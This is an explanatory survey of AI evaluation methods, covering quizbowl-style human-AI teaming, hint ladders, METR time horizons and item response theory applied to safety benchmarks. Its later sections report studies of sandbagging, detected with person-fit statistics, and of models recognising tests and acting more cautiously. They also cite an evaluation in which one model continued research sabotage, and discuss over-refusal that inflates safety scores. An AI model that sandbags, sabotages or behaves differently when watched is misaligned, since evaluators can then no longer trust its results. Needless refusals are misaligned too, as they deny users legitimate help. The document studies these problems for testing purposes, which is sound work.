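People alone had the right answer on only 3.6% of the parts, the difference between 81.2% and 77.6%. Most of their contribution must have come from choosing well between the agents, since a random choice would have scored 59.4%. The final score is about half a point above 81.2% because teams sometimes worked out an answer nobody had proposed. That half-point is doubtful, because the study's own rates for keeping, adopting and discovering right answers imply a team score of 79% or 80%.

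When the two agents disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Stated confidence helped little, because one agent's 90% could mean something quite different from another's. When people and agents disagreed, going by confidence did about as well as chance.

Agreement was a better guide, but it could also mislead teams. When one agent repeated the people's wrong answer and the other was right, the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. According to QANTA's account of the 2025 competition, teams that had discussed Luxembourg City on one bonus dropped it after the agents suggested Bonn and Brussels.

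Gor and colleagues report that teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9%. The researchers conclude that people relied on the agents too little more often than too much. Carroll draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same study, that people believe in themselves less than they should. Neither conclusion is very secure, because the study had 1,440 decisions in all and the two rates correspond to only about 10 and 22 cases.

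The tossups provide stronger evidence of a human advantage. People were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes, compared with 29.4% for the agents. One agent was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered Willy Wonka with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its team muted it immediately. Muting agents improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, although they usually did so too late.

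These results come from a small group of expert players and from questions written to target known weaknesses of people and models. People would probably add less to a team on ordinary questions, where an agent is more often right.

Live matches are also expensive to run, so the QANTA 2026 leaderboard uses a cheaper substitute for bonuses. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, takes the human's place, and a system's score is how much GPT-4o-mini's accuracy improves when it sees the system's advice. Das and Provath describe their 33.8% adoption rate as the share of recommendations that human captains accepted, but by the leaderboard's definition, GPT-4o-mini accepted them. This score can rank systems by how much they help another model, but researchers still need human players to learn whether people can spot a confident mistake.

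## Graded difficulty in coding, science and agent tests

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger think quizbowl's central idea can transfer to other fields, though they don't expect those fields to adopt its format. They suggest offering several views of the same problem, from difficult to easy. In an image test, a system could first see a blurred image and then sharper ones. For a text question, testers could add information in stages, such as what a pronoun refers to or which of two people with the same name the question means. Testers can then score each system by how little information it needs. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger did not test this suggestion.

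### A procedure for hints

The idea suits tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass tests or a calculation with one answer.

1. Write the task without help, and make sure the checker accepts correct solutions and rejects common wrong ones.
2. Write hints in order of how much they reveal. Each level repeats the hints before it, and none gives the final answer.
3. Run each level several times, always in a fresh session. Otherwise a system could build on its failed attempts, and testers couldn't tell whether the hint or the extra practice had helped.
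4. Record the lowest level that the system solves reliably, for example in four attempts out of five.
5. Check over many tasks that success rises with help, and rewrite any hint that lowers it.

Hints written for teaching and training offer examples for the second step. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model write three levels of hints under almost the same rules. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) uses eight levels for programming students. The first level only encourages the student. Later levels point to the relevant concept, describe the approach in words, or give pseudocode with the key lines left blank, and the last shows the whole solution. A test would leave out the last level but might keep the first as a control, because any improvement after encouragement alone wouldn't come from information in the hint.

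The fifth step matters because more help can make a model do worse. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer portions of a worked chain of reasoning. After its first success on a problem, the model succeeded at every later level on only 25–32% of the problems. Some of these reversals, where the model fails after succeeding with less help, may be due to chance. If a model's true chances of success at five levels are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, single attempts at each level will show at least one reversal 41% of the time.

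### An example with invented numbers

The following task and results are invented. A calendar program shows some weekly meetings an hour late. The system must fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix. The table gives the hints for this bug and the results for a set of 20 bugs, each with four hints of this kind.

| Level | Hint added at this level | Bugs first solved here by A | Bugs first solved here by B |
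|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | The late meetings all come after the clocks go forward in spring | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | The program stores times in universal time and adds 168 hours to get the next meeting | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | It should add seven days in local time and then convert the result | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Pseudocode for the repair, with one line left blank | 1 | 5 |
| – | Not solved at any level | 2 | 2 |

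Both systems solve six bugs without hints and 18 with all the hints, so neither pass rate distinguishes them. But A's median hint level is 1 and B's is 3. A usually needs only a hint about when the fault appears, while B often needs a description of the repair.

If an unsolved bug counts as level 5, the averages are 1.5 and 2.35. That lead is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be luck. With the same pattern over 100 bugs, the lead would be 3.6 standard errors. The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, which they probably aren't, so testers should publish the counts for each level as well.

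Hints can only make a task easier, so if two systems solve all 20 bugs without hints, they tie at level 0 and adding hints can't separate them. A test for leading models therefore has to start with tasks that those models usually fail without hints.

### What tests with hints have found

The clearest evidence that hints improve a ranking comes from weak models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues tested seven models whose success rates on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, ranged from 0.06% to 0.81%. If each model tried every problem once, even the best would solve only about half a problem on average, so most scores would be zero. The researchers then showed each model the beginning of a worked solution, without the final answer. With these hints, one attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts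 without them. On 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one hinted attempt per question ranked models about as accurately as six unhinted ones.

The AIME ranking was most accurate when models saw 70% of the solution, and much less accurate when they saw all of it. For Humanity's Last Exam, though, showing the whole solution worked best.

The study also supports a link with IRT. Within a family of models, accuracy roughly followed a logistic curve in

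β₁C + β₂H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute and H is the amount of help. In IRT terms, a hint lowers a problem's difficulty by about the same amount for every model in the family. This breaks down when a model is too weak to use the hint. Some small models solved at most 12% of a set of school mathematics problems even when they saw the whole solution except the answer.

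Hints of this kind require a correct solution. For Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues left out the questions it couldn't solve. Leaving these out does no harm when ranking weak models, but it removes many of the questions that would distinguish strong ones.

The evidence is thinner for leading models. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hints that puzzle authors had written for people on a puzzle website. On about 40 puzzles, removing the hints reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 55.3% to 44.7% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%, drops of four and six puzzles. About 210 other puzzles had no hints, so conditions were the same in both runs, yet about one verdict in ten changed. At that rate, chance would typically change the score on 40 puzzles by about two puzzles. The hints probably helped both models, but there is too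 little data to show which needed them more.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) came closest to scoring the least information a system needs. A model had to work out the main idea of a recent research paper by asking multiple-choice questions, and it assigned a probability to each possible answer. A second model with knowledge of the paper picked the right answers. Each right answer counted as −log₂ p bits of information, where p was the probability the first model had assigned to it. An answer assigned 50% counted as one bit, and one assigned 30% counted as 1.74 bits.

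If a successful run takes K bits of guidance in total, the same model would reach the idea without help with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. An unguided model would make the same choices that often if it picked its answers at random according to its stated probabilities. For a run that takes 10 bits, the probability of unguided success is therefore at least 1 in 1,024.

Over 87 papers, Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, compared with 102.4 for GLM 5.3, an open model. At 69.9 bits, a model's chance of producing the idea in one try is at least about 1 in 10²¹, and it may be much higher because the model could reach the idea by other routes. A poorly calibrated model that puts too little probability on the right answers also needs more bits, even if it could have produced the idea.

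None of these studies tested whether a ladder of hints ranks leading models on coding or science tasks more reliably than adding more tasks would. The case for using hints this way rests mainly on results from weak models and on the analogy with quizbowl.

### Starting agents partway through

An agent's task has many steps, so testers can make it easier by doing some of them first. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before They Can Solve* with base models, which haven't yet been trained to use tools and almost never finish a realistic coding task from the beginning. The researchers replayed successful runs by stronger agents and found the step at which the code first passed its tests. They gave each base model everything before that step and 16 attempts to finish the task.

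The resulting ranking of ten base models had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking of their fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The replayed runs came from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the correlation. But another measure, the probability that a model assigns to the successful step, had a correlation of 0.964 with runs from a different benchmark.

Other agent tests give partial credit for milestones. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) describes an agent that had to read population densities from images and then choose channels by their cost and exposure. The agent earned 0.31 of the available credit without help, 0.62 with the correct densities, and 0.85 with a hint about the right algorithm. But in the last run it used its own wrong densities, so its highest milestone score came with a wrong final answer. Testers should report completed tasks separately from milestones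 and check that an agent still uses earlier hints when it gets a new one.

A hint that contains several facts can show that missing information matters without showing which fact made the difference. In *Memphis* (2026), a simulated task scored in lamps, a hint raised the average for an agent called Sol from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial. The hint covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, and how well phone stands worked despite being scarce. Without it, Sol turned down folding stands because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with its budget. According to the study's own analysis, the stands mattered most, but giving the facts one at a time would have measured the effect of each.

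### Tiers and higher bars

Difficulty tiers are simpler to make than hints, because each tier contains different problems rather than several versions of the same one. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, has four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the hardest tier as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. In an early trial, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

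A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 was still harder for this model, as intended, though not by much. Claude Fable 5 then scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on a revised Tier 4, The Decoder reported, so the top tier was no harder than the others for that model. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which leaves almost no room to rank stronger models.

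The next test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, was much harder. It consists of 68 problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none. The drop from 98% to 3% is like a difficulty cliff in a tossup. The new test leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it can't yet rank the four systems that scored zero.

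Testers can also control difficulty directly. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), an agent fills 1 to 21 empty slots in a plan, with up to 25 decoys as tempting wrong choices. More decoys led to lower scores. Testers can easily fill gaps between tiers by changing the number of slots or decoys, but only for the kind of difficulty that these create.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compares ways of grading the same runs. One of its examples, ALE-Bench, contains 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved. When passing meant beating the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten were statistically tied. Grading by contest score separated these ten into three groups.

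Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated newer models somewhat better, but 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every task. Using six pass marks per task separated both newer and older models. These pass marks work much like the clues in a tossup, except that they measure how good the result is instead of how much help was needed.

Giving partial credit for scores below the human median left the newer models tied, because most of them already scored above it. On a benchmark for speeding up code, partial credit for results below an expert's helped separate the models. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail grading worked best. The right kind of partial credit therefore depends on where models currently score.

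### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, puts tasks on a scale of human working time. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and it uses estimates for some of the others. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has the form

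P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.7, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an 8-hour one. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

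This is close to the two-parameter IRT curve, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. But IRT estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers, while METR bases it on how long people take to do the task. The scale therefore has a unit that outsiders understand, and adding new models doesn't shift it. METR fits a slope for each agent instead of each task, so the curve gives no discrimination value for flagging faulty tasks.

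The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI agents, which is true only on average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the time people take determined difficulty, the agent would have roughly an even chance on each of these tasks and would succeed in six out of six attempts on only about one in 64.

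Models have now reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and even an expanded set was nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates as about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When an agent solves nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and a few failures on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

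METR can then report a lower bound or build longer tasks. Longer tasks are expensive because timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, even if they all succeed. New tasks also have to give results comparable with those from the old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds the same doubling time, 196 days, in the trends from the original and expanded task sets. But both trends use the old estimates for the earliest models, so some agreement was likely.

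### Why agents are harder to grade than quizbowl players

Quizbowl clues all point to one answer, but a task may have several good solutions. Level 3 in the calendar example describes one repair. A system already working on a different repair may have to start again, and its score would then measure how well it follows someone else's plan. Testers can reduce this problem by giving facts about the fault before suggesting a method. They could also let the system choose its questions, as Wen and colleagues did.

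Agents can also find missing information themselves. For example, an agent could discover the first hint by running the calendar program with different dates. This is a real skill, but a different one from recognising the cause from the bug report, so testers should record how much each agent looked up or tried. *EA-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks such as comparing supplier quotations, counts the facts an agent requests and how often it asks the user for clarification. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, counts actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

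Doing some steps for an agent raises its success rate even if it learns nothing from them. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task will finish the task 35% of the time. If testers complete the first five steps, that rises to 59% because the agent has fewer chances to fail. To measure the value of knowing those steps, testers could compare this result with a version in which the agent is told the first five steps but still has to carry them out.

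Extra computing can have a similar effect to a hint. On FrontierMath's first three tiers, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before, and the last added only 1.5 points. Systems should therefore have the same computing budget at every level of help. Testers should also try spending as much on extra unaided attempts as they spend on writing hints, to see whether the hints separate the systems any better.

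## Applying the methods to safety evaluations

A program can check the result of a coding task, but many safety evaluations measure conduct, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Informed people may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so there may be no single right answer. More of a trait isn't always better either. For example, a model that refuses every question about poisons avoids helping poisoners but also fails a parent who asks whether a houseplant is toxic.

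The model may also have an incentive to score well. It can raise its score on a test of conduct just by behaving more cautiously than it does with ordinary users, whereas its score on a closed-book test of knowledge is limited by what it knows and by luck.

### What eight safety benchmarks measure

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They graded each answer by its benchmark's prescribed method. They then removed questions that had no valid grades or didn't separate any models, which left 5,067.

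| Benchmark | What earns credit | Questions | Grader | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
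| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | 817 | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Word matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | 200 | Word matching | Contextual harm |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the groups in two steps. They first fitted the two-parameter IRT curves to each benchmark separately, treating the answer that earns credit as the right one, which gave each model eight ability scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete grades to look for a few underlying traits that would explain why some of these scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

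The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the first two. Some statistical criteria supported three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" robust. They also chose the factors' names themselves to summarise which benchmarks grouped together. The groups match the grading methods exactly, with language models grading every benchmark in the first group and word matching used for both in the third. Some of the apparent differences in conduct may therefore be differences in grading. Regrading all eight benchmarks with one method would help settle this.

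This problem doesn't affect the result for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because language models graded all the benchmarks involved. Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, but both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

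If a model's safety score is a simple average of benchmark scores, a developer could improve it by making the model refuse indiscriminately. Suppose a model becomes stricter and gains 10 points on each of the five benchmarks that reward refusal, but loses 30 points on OR-Bench-Hard. If the other two scores stay the same, its average over the eight benchmarks rises by 2.5 points.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so that all three scores rise with refusal. A test of 25 adaptively chosen questions then reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But this average measures how strict a model is, which isn't the same as how safe it is.

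A single benchmark can also mix different kinds of behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* analyses 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench questions, including requests for copyrighted text. IRT predicted held-out results better when each model had separate abilities for direct harmful requests, requests within a longer context, and copyright requests. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it has memorised it.

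This mixing can create apparent differences between developers. When the analysis used one overall ability, OpenAI and Anthropic models of equal ability still performed differently on 13 questions. With three separate abilities, they differed on only one. The analysis may have counted some real differences between the companies as differences in these abilities, so the drop doesn't show that their models behave alike.

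### Shorter safety tests

Running thousands of safety questions on every version of a model is expensive, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and a second group tried to shorten the tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard using about ten adaptively chosen questions, with 18–34% less error than with ten random questions. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, the adaptive questions are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones.

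The advantage of adaptive over random choice had fallen to 4–21% at 25 questions, and by 50 questions random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive choice remained useful for estimating the average over all eight, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Random choice needed about 55 questions to match 25 adaptive ones, but the two methods converged beyond 100 questions.

Fixed tests of 25 questions, one for each of the three factors, also had lower error than random ones. The error was about a quarter lower for refusal strictness but only slightly lower for contextual harm (0.065 compared with 0.067).

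In any such selection, the questions that look most discriminating may do so by luck. To check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and re-estimated their discrimination using the other. On AdvBench, the questions kept only 28% of their original discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values.

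Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran a similar study at about the same time with six benchmarks. Only one of these, HarmBench, was also in the larger study. They measured how well a short test reproduced the ranking of ten models that they had left out of the fitting.

On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, six adaptively chosen questions reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. Spagliardi and colleagues describe this as a 99.9% reduction in questions. But 38 random questions reached 0.93, a 99.3% reduction, so most of the reduction comes from using a small sample rather than from choosing questions adaptively.

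Choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than choosing them adaptively. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 with 3,000. On HarmBench, 17 random questions did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones (0.92 versus 0.90). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection did better on HarmBench, but the two results are compatible because their study measured error in the score, used more models and seems to have left out the copyright questions.

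Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models whose scores are clustered near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That range exaggerates the evidence that the models differ. On a question with a discrimination of 1, raising the chance of a safe answer from 99% to 99.9% takes 2.3 units of ability, the same as raising it from 50% to 91%. Over 1,000 such questions, the first increase adds nine safe answers and the second adds about 410.

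One of the six benchmarks, WMDP (Bio), tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and counts a correct answer as unsafe. This may be a reasonable way to measure danger, but it measures conduct poorly because a model can look safe by knowing little biology.

### Improbable patterns of answers

IRT can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that refuses subtle harmful requests should nearly always refuse blatant ones. Person-fit statistics flag models whose answers break this kind of pattern, much as examiners flag students who fail easy questions but pass hard ones.

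The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used starts from l, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that IRT assigned to the model's actual answers. It then compares l with the value expected at the model's estimated ability:

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a test has five blatant requests, which a model of a certain ability refuses 90% of the time, and five subtle ones, which it refuses 10% of the time. A model that refuses all the blatant requests and none of the subtle ones scores five out of ten, and its l_z is 1.05. A model that refuses three blatant requests and two subtle ones also scores five, but four of its answers are unlikely, so its l_z is −3.16.

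To test this on sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction covered every question in some runs, and in others only one category of harm or only questions that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers used 196 HarmBench questions and set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
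|---|---|---|
| One category of harm | 31 | 28 (90%) |
| Questions with a trigger phrase | 30 | 29 (97%) |
| Every question | 31 | 11 (35%) |

Person-fit misses most uniform sandbagging because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model. Uniform sandbagging raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, and comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of the runs of every kind.

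Each of these rates comes from about 30 runs. For 28 out of 31, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 98%. The comparison with past ability also assumes that the earlier estimate reflected the model's ordinary behaviour. A legitimate update could also change the model's ability.

If five of 100 models sandbag selectively, person-fit will flag nearly all five but also nine or ten of the others, so about two-thirds of its flags will be false. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that were following an instruction, so their detection rates may not apply to models trained to evade such checks.

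The same records can reveal whether a company has changed the model behind an online service. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared new answers from 16 services with stored answers to the same 500 questions and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Such comparisons have to allow for ordinary variation between runs. A typical service gave inconsistent results on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer questions but 25% of TruthfulQA questions, where small differences in wording can change whether an answer passes.

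### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Quiz writers try to write questions that players can answer only if they have the relevant knowledge. A safety test can do something similar by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so that a model has to recognise what makes one of them harmful.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives pairs of prompts about the same event or institution that differ in what the user wants. One prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the other asks the model to persuade people. It also describes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. A model that pattern-matches on vocabulary alone will refuse these too.

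The harmless prompt in each pair has to be difficult enough to be useful. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 new pairs in which the two prompts share important nouns and are each 12 to 14 words long. The set avoids harmless prompts that openly ask about protection, because models almost never refuse them. Models refused more ambiguous harmless prompts about 18–20% of the time.

Testers can also use pairs to give credit only for justified refusals. A model earns a point only if it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. The next table uses invented refusal rates and assumes that a model's two responses are independent.

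| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| B | 85% | 7% | 79% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A benchmark with only harmful requests would rank C first. Scoring by pairs puts it last, and B narrowly ahead of A.

This counts a needless refusal as heavily as a harmful answer, which many people would dispute. An alternative is to score as quizbowl does, where a team that never buzzes scores zero and a team that buzzes wrongly loses points. Testers could give one point for answering a harmless request, nothing for any refusal, and a penalty of h points for answering a harmful request. Over 100 pairs, A would score 80 − 5h, B would score 93 − 15h, and C would score zero. B leads only if h is below 1.3. With a penalty of nine points, A scores 35 and B scores −42, so B would score higher by refusing everything.

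The penalty h also determines when a model should answer. If the model assigns probability q to a request being harmful, answering gains (1 − q) − qh points on average, which is positive when q is below 1/(1 + h). With a penalty of nine, the threshold is 10%. A model needs good calibration to apply this threshold, and testers need to justify their choice of h, which should probably be much higher for weapons than for insults.

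Expert playtesting can show which labels are doubtful. Specialists could read the prompts without labels, decide which they would answer, and explain why. If they disagree about a prompt, testers can rewrite it or report it separately. The specialists might also prefer a partial answer that gives safe general advice, and pass-or-fail grading handles such answers badly. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, for example, counted a response as passing only if two language models both gave it the highest mark on a five-point scale.

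Playtesters should also ask whether a real user would make the request. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' recognition of tests depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. If no user would set a task, adding background detail may therefore do little to keep models from recognizing the test.

### Safety or recognition of the test

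Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing gives 50%. The results ranged from 76% to 89%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested did best.

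A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether this awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more and got higher safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such statements had little effect on behaviour.

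The model's interpretation of a test's purpose may explain some of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it interpreted it as a test of its safety.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the framing of harmful HarmBench requests for 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. These results don't fit the idea that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

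If recognising a test makes a model more cautious on every question, IRT will assign higher safety abilities to models that are better at recognising tests. The most obviously artificial questions may then have the highest discrimination, and a tester who picks questions by discrimination will keep them. The tester can't tell from the table of answers whether the fitted ability is safety, test recognition or a mixture.

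Testers can check for test recognition by giving each model two versions of a question that differ only in how much they resemble a test. If the ranking of models changes between versions, the original ranking depended partly on recognition. Nayan and colleagues included harmless prompts as a control, and compliance on these hardly changed. The choice of grader also matters, since a language model found 21 significant framing effects among 140 comparisons and a keyword search found one.

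Asking models whether they noticed the test isn't enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The internal activity also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test.

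The uncertainty already affects how evaluators read their results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models research tasks in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution in interpreting such results, partly because of growing evaluation awareness, so the gap between the two models may not be entirely due to a difference in safety. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

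AISI has responded by building a tool that simulates realistic working conditions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internal activity. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to each safety result. Readers would then know which results to doubt, but testers would still need paired versions of the questions to estimate how much awareness had changed the scores.

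## Replacing questions as models improve

Questions that one generation of models gets wrong are often easy for the next. Sung and colleagues tracked this with AdvScore, their measure of how far skilled people outperform skilled models. They calculated it for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding new models as they came out. TrickMe, the quizbowl set by Wallace and colleagues, had the highest score of the four datasets in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, which means skilled models now outperform the skilled people who answered those questions. AdvQA's score fell the least.

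The size of these declines is uncertain because the 2020 scores come from one model, the search system DPR. AdvQA also had less time to become easier, since people wrote its questions in 2023 and no model could have trained on them before then.

A comparison with GRACE, the newer set of adversarial tossups, shows that TrickMe had lost much of its difficulty by the time of GPT-4. Sung and colleagues found that after 60% of the clues, GPT-4 correctly answered 80% of TrickMe's questions but only 31% of GRACE's. They add that models were two to four times as accurate on TrickMe as on GRACE throughout the question, but that can't be true at the end, where GPT-4 got 52% on GRACE and twice that would be over 100%.

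### Why old questions get easier

A model may do better on an old adversarial set because it is more capable, because it saw the questions in training, or because it lacks some quirk of the model the writers were trying to fool. Translating the title of Brahms's variations into German, for example, fooled an early program but would probably not fool a current language model. Sung and colleagues mention both training on the data and fixed weaknesses as possible explanations, but acknowledge that the exact causes are hard to determine.

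Testers could separate the causes if they still had the old model and could write new questions in the old way. The scores in this table are invented.

| Questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, newly written | 55% | 85% |
| Adversarial, newly written against the old model | 30% | 80% |
| Adversarial, published years ago | 30% | 88% |

On the published set, the new model leads by 58 points. Eight of those points probably come from contamination, because the new model scores eight points lower on unseen questions of the same kind. Another 30 come from general improvement, measured by the gain on ordinary questions. The other 20 come from weaknesses that the new model doesn't share, since the gap between ordinary and adversarial questions has shrunk from 25 points to five. Some of those 20 may also reflect real skill, such as better handling of paraphrase. The calculation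 works only if the old and new questions are equally hard for people, so human players would have to try both.

The comparison of TrickMe with GRACE lacks these controls. GRACE's writers worked against GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than TrickMe's writers had, so GRACE's questions would be harder for GPT-4 even without contamination.

### A new season every year

Quizbowl keeps its questions from going stale by using a new set for each tournament. The set stays secret until the teams play, and writers then learn from it which clues to avoid next time. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger propose a blind test for AI that would also be new each year, partly because the most useful level of difficulty keeps changing. They also admire the post-mortems after tournaments, in which players praise the good questions and criticise the bad ones in detail.

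Current AI tests copy only parts of this.

| Test | New questions | Secret before use | Same date for all | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quizbowl tournament | Every time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
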